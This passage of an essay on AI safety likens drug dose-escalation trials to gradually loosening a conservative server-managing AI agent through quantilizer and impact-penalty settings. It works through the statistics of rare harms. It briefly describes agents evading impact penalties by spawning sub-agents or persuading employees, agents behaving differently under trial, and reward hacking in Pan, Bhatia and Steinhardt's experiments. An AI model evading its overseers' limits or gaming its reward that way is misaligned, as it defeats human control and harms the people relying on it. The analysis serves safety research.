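The company could borrow either method of choosing a first dose. To imitate the NOAEL, it would run the agent on test servers, find the loosest setting that did no harm there, and start the live system at a somewhat tighter one. But the test servers may differ from the real ones in a way that matters, just as a test animal may lack the drug's target. If the test servers hold no customer data, deleting their backups harms nobody, so a thousand harmless test runs would be no evidence that the agent leaves real backups alone.

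Imitating the MABEL means starting at a setting where the agent has no effect of its own. For a quantilizer, that setting is q = 1, where the agent copies the engineers. For an agent with an impact penalty, it is a penalty so large that the agent does nothing.

But doing nothing isn't always safe. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means crashing. The same applies to a server agent that has already taken over a job from the engineers, because somebody else has to do that job if the company makes the agent's penalty overwhelming.

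If the agent chooses a whole plan before acting, the company has an advantage over drug investigators, because it can check which plan the agent would choose at each setting without carrying any of them out. It could then find the first setting at which the agent would act at all, much as experiments on human cells help locate a drug's first effect. But someone still has to judge whether a plan is harmful. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may know of long-term effects that people cannot foresee, so the people judging the plans may be wrong about where the safe range ends.

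### Two objections to turning the dial

Armstrong and Levinstein raise two objections to their own proposal, which was to start with an overwhelming penalty weight μ and reduce it gradually.

Nobody knows how quickly to reduce μ. The operators might lower it a million times while the agent does nothing, and then the next step might take them past the whole safe range into the dangerous one.

For example, suppose the agent can do nothing, carry out a useful plan with utility 0.5 and impact 1, or cause a catastrophe with utility 1 and impact 10. Utility is the agent's own score, so a catastrophe can have the highest utility. The agent picks the option with the highest utility minus μ times impact, so it chooses the useful plan when μ is between about 0.056 and 0.5. If the operators start at μ = 1,000 and subtract 1 each time, the agent does nothing for 999 steps. The next step takes μ from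 1 to 0, which removes the penalty, and the agent chooses the catastrophe.

Smaller subtractions would solve the problem, and so would halving μ each time. After 11 halvings, μ is about 0.49 and the agent carries out the useful plan. So the first objection depends partly on how the operators measure their steps, though halving could also skip the safe range if that range were narrower.

The second objection, which Armstrong and Levinstein regard as central, is that there may be no safe range at all. If people can tell that the AI has acted, they may report and discuss it, and the news might affect economic policy or future AI development. An agent able to predict these consequences would count them as impact. Even a modest, useful act could then have a large impact simply because an AI had done it, so the agent would either do nothing or have a large effect on the world.

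This objection is most serious for a single, famous, very powerful AI, the kind of system Armstrong and Levinstein have in mind. It is less serious for an agent that restarts a server, because probably nobody outside the company will notice. But even in that case, the measure may count the direct effects of useful work, such as more customers using the restored service, as impact to avoid.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random selector would choose the stock if the AI were off. A year later, the AI's operators announce whether the chosen stock has outperformed all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it has. A world where the AI chose well should then resemble one where the random selector got lucky, so the AI can be useful without incurring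 a large penalty. The company could similarly exempt the effects of a restored service. But an exempted effect isn't necessarily safe, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI's exempted messages could still be very dangerous.

### A buffer between useful plans and catastrophes

Researchers working on impact penalties have since found a condition under which gradual loosening cannot skip the useful range. To state it, write I for a plan's measured impact and R for the agent's impact allowance, which equals 1/μ. (In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, R stood for the impact itself.) The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

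$$u - \frac{I}{R},$$

where the utility u lies between 0 and 1. Doing nothing has a utility and an impact of zero. Raising R loosens the agent.

This version makes it easy to choose a safe starting R. Any plan with an impact greater than R has a negative value, because its utility is at most 1 and its penalty is more than 1, so the agent would rather do nothing. If every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10, the agent cannot choose one while R is below 10.

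The agent prefers a plan with higher utility and higher impact to another plan when R exceeds the difference in their impacts divided by the difference in their utilities. In the example, it prefers the useful plan to doing nothing when R exceeds 1/0.5 = 2, and it prefers the catastrophe to the useful plan when R exceeds (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 18. The agent therefore chooses the useful plan for any R between 2 and 18.

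Now suppose the measured impact of the catastrophe is only 1.8. The agent then starts to prefer the catastrophe to doing nothing at R = 1.8, before the useful plan becomes worthwhile. At every higher R it also prefers the catastrophe to the useful plan, so it never chooses the useful plan, however small the steps in R.

A set of plans is α-buffered if

$$R_{\text{cat}} \ge (1+\alpha)\,R_{\text{sat}},$$

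where α is positive. By $R_{\text{sat}}$, the agent is sure to have reached a satisfactory plan, and below $R_{\text{cat}}$ no catastrophe can be its best option. If the operators start with a low enough R and never multiply it by more than 1 + α in one step, at least one of their settings will fall between the two values. With the catastrophe's impact at 10, the usable range runs from 2 to 18, so α is 8 and each step can multiply R by up to 9.

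In practice the company can't list every plan. A theorem gives a buffer from four numbers instead, provided that the following premises hold:

- Every catastrophic plan has a measured impact of at least C.
- The company would be satisfied with any utility from a to b.
- Every plan in that range has a measured impact of at most S, leaving aside plans that another plan beats on utility without having more impact.
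- At least one such plan reaches the top of the range, b.

Once R passes S/(b − a), the plan at the top of the range is better than every plan with a utility below a, including doing nothing. A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1, and it has to beat a satisfactory plan with a utility of at least a and an impact of at most S. It cannot do so until R reaches (C − S)/(1 − a). Dividing the second value by the first gives the condition for an α-buffer:

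$$\left(\frac{C}{S}-1\right)\frac{b-a}{1-a} \;\ge\; 1+\alpha.$$

Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan, and satisfactory utilities range from 0.4 to 0.7. The left side is 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so α is 3.5 and the company can multiply R by up to 4.5 at each step. If catastrophes have only three times the impact, the left side is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee a buffer.

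The company also needs to know the scale of its impact measure. If it changes the units so that the useful plan has an impact of 0.01 and the catastrophe 0.1, the usable range is R = 0.02 to 0.18, and starting at R = 1 is catastrophic. It is safer to start with R equal to the impact of some trivial act, such as restarting an idle test machine.

Suppose that act has an impact of 0.01 in the original units. Raising R by 0.01 at a time would take about 200 steps to reach the usable range, whereas multiplying it by 4.5 each time would take four. Each step needs enough runs to check for harm, so a company that knows its buffer could save a lot of time by taking larger steps. But a company that overestimates its buffer could step past the useful plan.

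### A hard limit instead of a penalty

The operators could also use R as a hard limit, so that the agent takes the highest-utility plan with an impact of at most R. This sometimes gives a usable range when the penalty gives none. The table keeps the useful plan at utility 0.5 and impact 1, and the catastrophe at utility 1.

| Impact of the catastrophe | Usable range with a penalty | Largest safe multiple per step | Usable range with a hard limit | Largest safe multiple per step |
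|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 18 | 9 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 2.2 | 2 to 2.4 | 1.2 | 1 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.8 | None | None | 1 to 1.8 | 1.8 |

(The operators should keep each multiple slightly below the figure in the table, since the agent may choose the catastrophe at the upper end of a range.)

Any plan the agent would choose under the penalty at some value of R is also one it would choose under some hard limit, but the reverse is not true. However, an agent under a hard limit has no reason to reduce its impact until it reaches the limit, whereas an agent under a penalty will give up a little utility to avoid a lot of impact.

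Neither method necessarily takes into account evidence that the agent's goal is right. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* proposes a schedule in which the penalty fades as the AI gathers evidence that it has the correct utility function. This addresses the reason for having a penalty more directly than counting outages does. But the AI would be judging the evidence for reducing its own penalty. A company using this schedule would need people to check that evidence, just as investigators in a drug trial decide when to raise the dose.

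### Do catastrophes have a high measured impact?

The theorem's most doubtful premise is that catastrophes have a far higher measured impact than useful plans. This was already false for the server agent, where deleting the backups had half the measured impact of restarting a stuck service.

An impact measure can also fail much more badly. Naiff and Goel discuss an agent that measures its impact by changes to large physical objects. The agent works out that its ordinary actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that over a billion years this will move the planets far from where they would otherwise have been. Compared with all that displaced mass, killing every human would add almost nothing to the measured impact. A measure therefore has to give weight to what people care about, so its designers cannot entirely avoid the subject of human values.

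A different kind of measure concerns what the agent is able to do. It penalizes an action a for changing how well the agent could pursue a list of other goals:

$$I(a) = \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_i(a)$ is the value the agent could achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $Q_i(\varnothing)$ is the value it could achieve after doing nothing.

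Suppose the server agent's list has three goals: keeping the website up, saving power and restoring yesterday's data. After doing nothing, it could achieve scores of 4, 3 and 3 on these goals.

| Action | Website | Power | Data | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stuck service | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Delete the backups | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Take control of every machine | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

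This measure ranks the actions much as the company would. Deleting the backups has four times the impact of a restart. If satisfactory plans have impacts of up to 0.05 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, the theorem gives a buffer with α = 0.5, so the company could raise R by 50% at each step. But if the designers leave data recovery off the list, deleting the backups has no measured impact, and the buffer disappears.

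The agent may also be able to evade the measure. Naiff and Goel describe an argument that an agent penalized for gaining abilities can create a second agent and let that one gain them. In the server case, the agent might write a separate program and give it control of every machine. The agent's own abilities would barely change, so the action would seem minor. Persuading an employee to take control on its behalf could have the same effect.

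This loophole does not work the same way against a penalty for losing abilities. But a powerful enough agent can do great harm while keeping all its abilities, so penalizing losses alone is not enough. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is better in this respect because it tracks facts about the world, regardless of which agent changes them.

Naiff and Goel suggest that people agree more about what counts as a large impact than about what is good. For example, two enemies may disagree about whether an invasion is right but agree that it is a major event. Designers could therefore train a model on human judgements of impact and, where people disagree, use the highest rating that anyone gives.

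That last rule is cautious, but it could shrink the buffer. Suppose most people rate the company's useful plans at 1 and catastrophes at 10, but one nervous reviewer rates the useful plans at 5. The ratio C/S then falls from 10 to 2, and with utilities from 0.4 to 0.7 the theorem no longer guarantees any buffer.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several AIs may together have a large impact even if each has little impact alone. If the company runs the agent on 1,000 clusters, each with an allowance of 1, the total impact could approach 1,000. Raising the allowance on one cluster first would not reveal a harm that appears only when the agents on all the clusters act together.

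### When behaviour changes suddenly

Naiff and Goel say that gradual loosening assumes a smooth transition from safe and ineffective behaviour to harmful and effective behaviour. The buffer condition is less demanding. In the example with an impact of 10, the agent switches abruptly from doing nothing to the useful plan at R = 2, and then to the catastrophe at R = 18. The company can still find the useful plan because the two jumps are far apart.

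A sudden change is more dangerous when the company predicts the next step from past ones, as the backup example showed for KL regularization. A quantilizer's step bound limits sudden changes if its assumptions hold.

Experiments have also found that agents' behavior can change suddenly as they become more capable. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards and varied factors such as the size of their neural networks and the length of training. More capable agents often scored better on the faulty reward and worse on the true objective, and in some cases the change came abruptly at a threshold. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, larger networks learned to stop cars from merging onto a highway, which kept traffic on the highway moving fast but left other drivers waiting.

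The researchers tested small agents in simulations and varied their capability rather than a conservatism setting, so the results are only indirect evidence about loosening. They are more worrying for a company that upgrades its agent without changing the setting.

The buffer example shows why. Suppose R is 20, a value at which the catastrophe is the agent's best plan. Suppose also that the agent compares only a few randomly generated plans, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the catastrophic one.

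| Plans the agent compares | Chance that it finds the catastrophic plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An agent that compares ten plans would usually choose the useful one, and after a few dozen runs without an incident the company might conclude that R = 20 is acceptable. If the company then installs a model that compares 10,000 plans, the agent will almost certainly choose the catastrophe on its first run. The company should therefore treat an upgraded agent like a new drug, starting it at a low setting and on one cluster first.

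## The tolerated rate of harm and the evidence each step needs

Every escalation design needs a tolerable rate of harm. Cancer investigators usually aim for a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) in 20 to 33 per cent of patients, and about 30 patients are enough to notice a dose with a DLT rate far outside that range. An AI developer worried about a catastrophe needs a rate thousands of times lower, and checking a lower rate takes more runs.

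### Why cancer trials accept so much toxicity

Investigators adopted these targets for chemotherapy. The FDA's final guidance on cancer doses, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), explains that chemotherapy drugs had steep dose–response curves and were not very specific to their biological targets. Patients and doctors accepted substantial toxicity because the disease was life-threatening and they had no effective alternative. Clinical Trials Arena notes that toxicity is less acceptable in diseases that patients are more likely to survive.

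Doctors can also treat most DLTs. If a patient's white blood cell count drops, for example, they can pause the drug, wait for the count to recover and resume at a lower dose. So a target of 25 per cent doesn't mean investigators accept permanent injury in a quarter of their patients.

They also assumed that a drug's benefit rises in line with its dose, an old principle that Precision Oncology News describes in *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*. If that is true, the best dose is the largest one patients can tolerate, and investigators can find it by counting side effects without measuring whether the drug works. According to AACR, benefit and toxicity rise together for chemotherapy, but newer drugs usually reach their full effect before their full toxicity.

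These reasons mostly don't apply to an AI agent that runs a company's servers. The company's customers are not desperate, nobody can restore data once the backups are gone, and a looser setting may add risk without making the agent more useful.

### The FDA's move away from the maximum tolerated dose

In 2021 the FDA launched Project Optimus to change how companies choose cancer doses. Many newer drugs act on a specific molecular target and are taken for months or years, but a Phase I trial mostly counts severe side effects in the first few weeks. Mild diarrhoea would not count as a DLT, but a patient who has it every day for a year may stop taking the drug. AACR cites a report that nearly half of patients in late-stage trials of one class of targeted drugs needed dose reductions. AACR also says the FDA has required further dosing studies for more than half of recently approved cancer drugs.

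Sotorasib, Amgen's lung cancer drug, is a well-known example. Precision Oncology News reports that the drug's Phase I trial aimed for the usual DLT rate and tested daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg. The investigators judged the highest dose to be well tolerated, although 58 of the trial's 129 patients had serious complications. The FDA approved the 960 mg dose in 2021 on condition that Amgen compare it with 240 mg. Mark Ratain, a cancer pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, thinks even 120 mg might have the full effect. In Amgen's comparison, tumours shrank in about 33 per cent of patients on 960 mg and 25 per cent of those on 240 mg. The lower dose was therefore not clearly as good, but it had much of the effect with a quarter of the drug. The approved dose stayed at 960 mg.

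The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that companies compare several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The comparison doesn't have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better. Lesley Seymour of the Canadian Cancer Trials Group told Precision Oncology News that investigators should ideally escalate until they have three or four tolerable doses, then randomize patients among them to find the lowest dose with the best effect.

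According to AgencyIQ's analysis of comments on the 2023 draft, the National Cancer Institute objected to exposing many more patients to drugs that might not work, and wanted dose comparisons to wait for clear evidence of benefit. The drug industry's trade association warned about underdosing people with a deadly disease. The Association for Clinical Oncology replied that better dosing studies would make later trials of promising drugs more likely to succeed and would spare patients poorly tolerated doses.

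The FDA has not reversed this position since. It has drafted similar advice for radioactive cancer drugs, and in September 2025 it began a research project on randomized dose-selection trials, acknowledging in the project description that the best way to run them is still unknown. In November 2026 it published a draft guidance, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors*, open for comment until 11 January 2027. According to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026), protocols under the draft should still fix an escalation rule in advance and have investigators watch for DLTs for at least one treatment cycle. So escalation remains standard, but investigators should no longer assume that the highest tolerable dose is the right one.

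### Stopping when the agent does the job

Similarly, the company should stop loosening the server agent at the most conservative setting that does the job, even if looser ones also seem tolerable. Suppose the agent is a quantilizer that saves the company nothing per run at q = 1, $6 at q = 0.5, $9 at q = 0.2 and $10 at q = 0.1. If the company needs to save $8 per run to justify the agent's running costs, it should stop at q = 0.2.

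The size of the potential loss strengthens the case for stopping. Suppose losing the main disks and the backups together would cost $10 million. Moving from q = 0.2 to q = 0.1 gains $1 per run, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than one such loss per 10 million runs. The company would need tens of millions of runs to check that.

To stop early, the company must measure usefulness at every step, which the 3+3 design does not do. This is fairly easy, because savings show up in almost every run. The company must also test settings that are too tight to be useful. According to Precision Oncology News, Merck did not do the equivalent for its cancer drug Keytruda. Merck compared 2 mg/kg with 10 mg/kg and chose 2, but Ratain and his coauthors objected that no randomized study had tried a lower dose, so nobody could say that 2 was the lowest effective one. A company that starts at q = 1 and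 loosens gradually will pass through these overly tight settings anyway.

### How many quiet runs rule out a rare harm

Suppose the company makes n independent runs at one setting and none ends in catastrophe. If the true probability of a catastrophe is p per run, the chance of such a quiet record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

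$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once n is above about 30. (If the runs share a flaw, they carry less information than n independent runs, and the true bound is higher.)

| Patients or runs, none with the harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
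| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A 3+3 trial can escalate the dose after three patients have no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), but that result cannot rule out a DLT rate of 60 per cent. To rule out a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe.

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, those 30,000 runs would produce three catastrophes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95 per cent. The test can detect a dangerous setting only by letting it do its damage. A stricter limit doesn't help, because ruling out 1 in a million takes 3 million runs, which would again produce three catastrophes on average if that were the true rate. The company could settle for less confidence, but then it would learn less:

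| Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Quiet runs needed | Catastrophes expected in that many runs if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,900 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 16,100 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 30,000 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46,000 | 4.6 |

If the company stopped at the first catastrophe, it would expect 0.95 catastrophes instead of three. Medicine has similar rules. For trials without dose escalation, FDA training slides give the example of halting after one death or two life-threatening events. Stopping helps in medicine because it spares the remaining patients, but it does little for a company that the first catastrophe puts out of business.

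If the company skipped the trial and deployed the agent at that setting, the first 30,000 ordinary runs would carry the same risk as the trial, probably with less careful monitoring. But the company shouldn't assume that the trial itself is safe.

If the company survives a catastrophe, it may be tempted to call the event a fluke and continue. With one event in n runs, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 runs in total to bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000. Extending the trial also weakens the test. A setting whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 passes the original test 5 per cent of the time, but 7.6 per cent if the company allows an extension after a single catastrophe.

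### Errors across several steps

The company plans several loosening steps, and its evidence could mislead it at any of them. Suppose it calculates a 95 per cent bound at each of five settings. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

To reduce that to about 5 per cent, the company would need 99 per cent confidence at each step. With a harm limit of 1 in 10,000 runs, five steps would then take about 230,000 runs without harm instead of 150,000.

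The company can avoid this extra burden by fixing the limit, the number of runs and the order of the settings beforehand, and stopping permanently at the first failure. It then loosens too far only if the first setting that is truly over the limit passes by chance, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent, however many settings are on the list.

But a company that has invested in an agent probably wouldn't give up permanently after a failure. It would retrain the agent and start a new trial. If it tested five versions, all with true rates of harm just over the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is 23 per cent. The company might then deploy that version and regard the earlier failures as problems it had fixed.

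### Carrying evidence from one quantilizer setting to the next

A quantilizer lets the company use runs at one setting as evidence about a looser one. Suppose the agent has completed 3,000 runs at q = 0.10 without a catastrophe, which supports an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the catastrophe rate. Halving q at most doubles the expected harm if the step bound's assumptions hold. The company can therefore put an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the catastrophe rate at q = 0.05 before the agent makes any runs at that setting.

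In effect, each quiet run at q = 0.10 counts as half a run at q = 0.05. If the company then adds 3,000 quiet runs at q = 0.05, it has the equivalent of 4,500 at that setting, and the bound falls to about 0.07 per cent. The carried-over bound adds no new statistical error, because it follows from the first bound by arithmetic.

But carrying evidence forward does not make it any safer to collect. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at q = 0.05 using only runs at q = 0.10, the company needs 60,000 runs without a catastrophe. If the true rate at q = 0.05 is 1 in 10,000, the rate at q = 0.10 must be at least 1 in 20,000, so 60,000 runs would again produce at least three catastrophes on average.

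The engineers' past work is an exception, because they have already taken those risks. At q = 1 the agent copies the engineers, so the company can treat every job in its logs as a run at q = 1, which counts as one twentieth of a run at q = 0.05. A log of 600,000 jobs without a catastrophe would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at q = 0.05. Ten engineers who each do 50 jobs a day would produce such a log in about five years.

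This works only if the trusted distribution matches what the engineers actually did and today's servers resemble those in the logs. Survivorship can also make the logs misleading. If losing all its data would have closed a company, then every company still in business has a log with no such loss, including any whose engineers were reckless but lucky. Records from failed companies would help correct this, if anyone kept them.

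### Reactions that appear after approval

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare reactions and do not expect trials to find them all. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It involved a harm at almost exactly the rate in the example above. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and can block it. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the vaccinated group about 39 per cent of the time, so the trials gave little reason to suspect the vaccine.

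By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, doctors had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran much larger trials to check for this reaction. Each trial enrolled more than 60,000 infants and vaccinated about half of them, close to the 30,000 that the 3/n rule gives. Intussusception also occurs without a vaccine, so the investigators had to compare two groups instead of checking for zero cases. Neither trial found an increase, but monitoring did after both vaccines were in wide use. The CDC puts the increase at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. Doctors still recommend both vaccines because rotavirus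 is a greater danger.

Late discovery is acceptable in this system because each reaction harms one child, and doctors can usually treat intussusception if they catch it early. The harm grows in proportion to the number of people exposed, so regulators have time to notice a pattern and stop. A company could rely on the same kind of monitoring for outages, but not for an event that destroys everything at once, because the first warning would come too late to prevent any of the loss.

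### Can other knowledge replace some of the runs?

A developer might reasonably object that the 3/n rule considers only the number of runs without harm. Engineers also know how their systems work, and they can test parts separately or simulate the whole, so they don't need to test 30,000 aeroplanes to learn that they are safe.

The FDA has recently accepted more arguments of this kind. An FDA (2026) announcement of draft guidance on animal testing for cancer drugs says that some tests may be unnecessary if the drug has no biological activity for the test to detect. In some cases, companies could replace three-month primate studies with an assessment of all the existing evidence. The agency also now asks for one rigorous trial by default, instead of two, before approving a new drug. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) explains that the second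 trial was meant to confirm that the first result was not a fluke. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that evidence of how the drug works and data on related drugs can now help make up for the missing trial. Analysts quoted in the article expect the FDA to keep asking for more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, objects in the same article that he has worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and less well in a second.

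That policy is about whether a drug works, which investigators can see in an ordinary trial. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 is much harder to predict from the drug's mechanism. TeGenero also had a theory of how TGN1412 would act, but the first six men to receive it became critically ill.

One way for the company to use prior knowledge about the server agent is to count it as imaginary quiet runs. If that knowledge is equivalent to m quiet runs, the company's 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm after n real ones is about 3/(m + n). To reach a bound of 1 in 10,000 after 3,000 real runs, it needs m = 27,000, which means it was already 95 per cent sure before the first run that the rate was below 1 in 9,000. The 3,000 runs add very little to that belief, so the company should be able to explain where the belief came from.

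Knowledge of the mechanism can do better when a catastrophe requires several separate failures. Suppose the company loses its data only if the agent erases a main disk and a separate backup system also fails. The company could test each part in 300 runs, using a spare disk and a dummy backup. If neither fails, each failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 after 600 runs instead of 30,000, and a failure in either test would cost almost nothing. (The chance that at least one of the two bounds is too low is up to about 10 per cent, so the company may want somewhat more runs.)

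The multiplication assumes the two failures are independent. If the agent can reach the backup system, the same mistaken belief that some data is junk may lead it to erase both copies. The joint failure rate could then be as high as 1 per cent, a hundred times the calculated limit. The company could make independence more plausible by keeping the backups where the agent can't reach them, which would probably improve safety more than several thousand runs without an incident.

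Simulation removes the danger of testing, since an agent that destroys simulated data does no real harm. But it may omit the situations that cause real catastrophes. Suppose a simulation reproduces a fraction c of the real catastrophe rate. After n simulated runs without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the real rate is 3/(cn). To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 runs if c is 1 and 300,000 if c is 0.1, which may still be feasible. If c is zero, because the catastrophe depends on something nobody thought to simulate, no number of runs is enough. The company cannot learn c from the simulation itself. It can compare simulated and real rates of common harms such as outages, but a simulation that reproduces the outage rate accurately may still leave out the rare event.

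## Harm that is delayed, missed or hidden

The 3/n rule counts runs in which nobody recorded a harm, but some of those runs may have caused harm that hasn't appeared yet or that nobody noticed. The agent may also have behaved better during the trial than it will afterwards. The company can deal with late harm by waiting and with unnoticed harm by looking harder, but neither will help if the agent treats a trial differently from ordinary work.

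### Side effects that appear late

Investigators count a DLT only if it appears within an observation window, usually the first treatment cycle of about 28 days. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* explains that this window suited chemotherapy, which generally causes DLTs early, but doesn't suit drugs that act through the immune system. Among 576 melanoma patients who took one such drug, nivolumab, the median time to a side effect ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) cites trials of another cancer drug, bortezomib, in which 54 per cent of DLTs came after the first cycle.

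A longer window catches more of these harms, but it slows the trial if every cohort has to complete the window before the next one starts. Even a 28-day window is awkward when patients arrive quickly. If one patient enrols each week, three of the first four may still be under observation when the fifth enrols.

Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), which makes use of patients who are still under observation. A patient who has completed two weeks of a six-week window without a DLT counts as one third of a full observation. If p is the probability of a DLT over the whole window and w is the fraction of the window completed, that patient contributes

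$$1 - wp$$

to the likelihood, instead of the 1 − p of a patient who has finished. A patient who has a DLT counts in full straight away. In Cheung and Chappell's simulations the method was about as accurate and safe as the ordinary CRM, and it could shorten a 12-year trial to between two and four years.

The four-dose example from the CRM section, with its target of 0.25, shows the effect. Three patients at level 2 are now two weeks into a six-week window, and none has had a DLT.

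| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLT probability at level 2 over six weeks | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability that one patient has no DLT in two weeks | 0.895 | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| Probability that all three have none | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New weight on this value of k | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The estimated DLT rates are 0.21 at level 3 and 0.33 at level 4, so the next cohort receives level 3. If the same three patients had completed all six weeks, the estimates would have been 0.16 and 0.28, and the model would have selected level 4.

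### When enrolment outruns toxicity

Braun points out that these weights assume DLTs are equally likely at any time during the window. If DLTs come late, the early weeks provide less reassurance than the weights imply.

Suppose that three patients enrol each week in the same trial, and that every DLT occurs in a patient's sixth week of treatment. The model assigns the first cohort to level 2, the next two cohorts to level 3 and the next three to level 4. When the first cohort enters its sixth week, 18 patients have started treatment, nine of them at the highest dose, and nobody has had a DLT. The model counts this as 7.5 patients' worth of evidence of safety, although no patient has yet completed the sixth week. If the most toxic of the three curves is the true one, about nine of the 18 will go on to have DLTs. If the investigators had waited for the first cohort's results, only three people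 would have received the drug by then.

*Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* confirms that the TITE-CRM escalates too aggressively when enrolment is fast and toxicity is late. Investigators can reduce this risk by choosing more cautious weights. In a head and neck cancer trial described in *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders*, a patient without a DLT has no weight before eight weeks, 60 per cent weight at eight weeks, 80 per cent at 12 weeks, and full weight only after a year. Braun also describes weights that adapt to when DLTs occur, and a rule that suspends enrolment if future patients are too likely to receive a dose that later proves toxic.

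Rules like these slow trials down, and investigators don't always keep to them. Yin and colleagues reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial in which two patients were supposed to complete nine weeks at one dose before anyone received the next. The fifth patient received the next dose when only one patient had finished. The trial took 75 weeks, whereas waiting for complete results each time would have taken 162. Yin and colleagues also found 57 per cent of the TITE-CRM trials they reviewed did not report when their DLTs occurred, so readers cannot check whether the weights were reasonable.

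### Late damage from the server agent

The company's agent can also do damage that takes time to appear. If it deletes a backup, nobody suffers until the main disk fails. If each main disk fails about once in four years, a one-month window would reveal only 2 per cent of the missing backups.

If the company knows how long its harms take to appear, it can weight its runs as the TITE-CRM weights patients. Suppose 30,000 runs have no recorded harm, but are so recent that only a third of any delayed harms would have appeared. They count as 10,000 runs, so the upper bound on the harm rate is 3 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. An automatic controller that adjusts q from recorded harms would have to allow for the same delay.

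When a company can check for deleted backups directly, that is better than waiting for the harm to appear. It could try to restore a sample of its backups every night and discover a deletion within a day. Doctors can sometimes detect harm early too, for example with a blood test that shows liver damage before the patient feels ill, but software is usually easier to inspect than the body.

The company also needs to record the setting in force for each of the agent's actions. Otherwise it may blame a loss discovered in March on the March setting when the agent caused it in January. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues for similar records in AI security testing. If an evaluator discovers after three months that it misconfigured a test, its customers should be able to find out whether their runs were affected.

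### Milder harms and near-misses

Most Phase I designs reduce a patient's side effects to a yes or a no, and a grade 2 side effect counts as a no. *A Bayesian Adaptive Design in Cancer Phase I Trials Using Dose Combinations* criticises this for discarding information. *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, a review of trial designs, still found the practice in more than 80 per cent of the articles it covered.

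Designs that use the milder grades can slow escalation sooner. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024) propose one in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* that raises the dose by less after a patient has a grade 2 side effect than after a patient has nothing worse than grade 1. They assume that a higher dose multiplies the odds of "grade 2 or worse" and of "grade 3 or worse" by the same factor. Under this assumption, a step that doubles the odds of at least a moderate side effect also doubles the odds of a severe one, so investigators can learn about severe toxicity from moderate toxicity.

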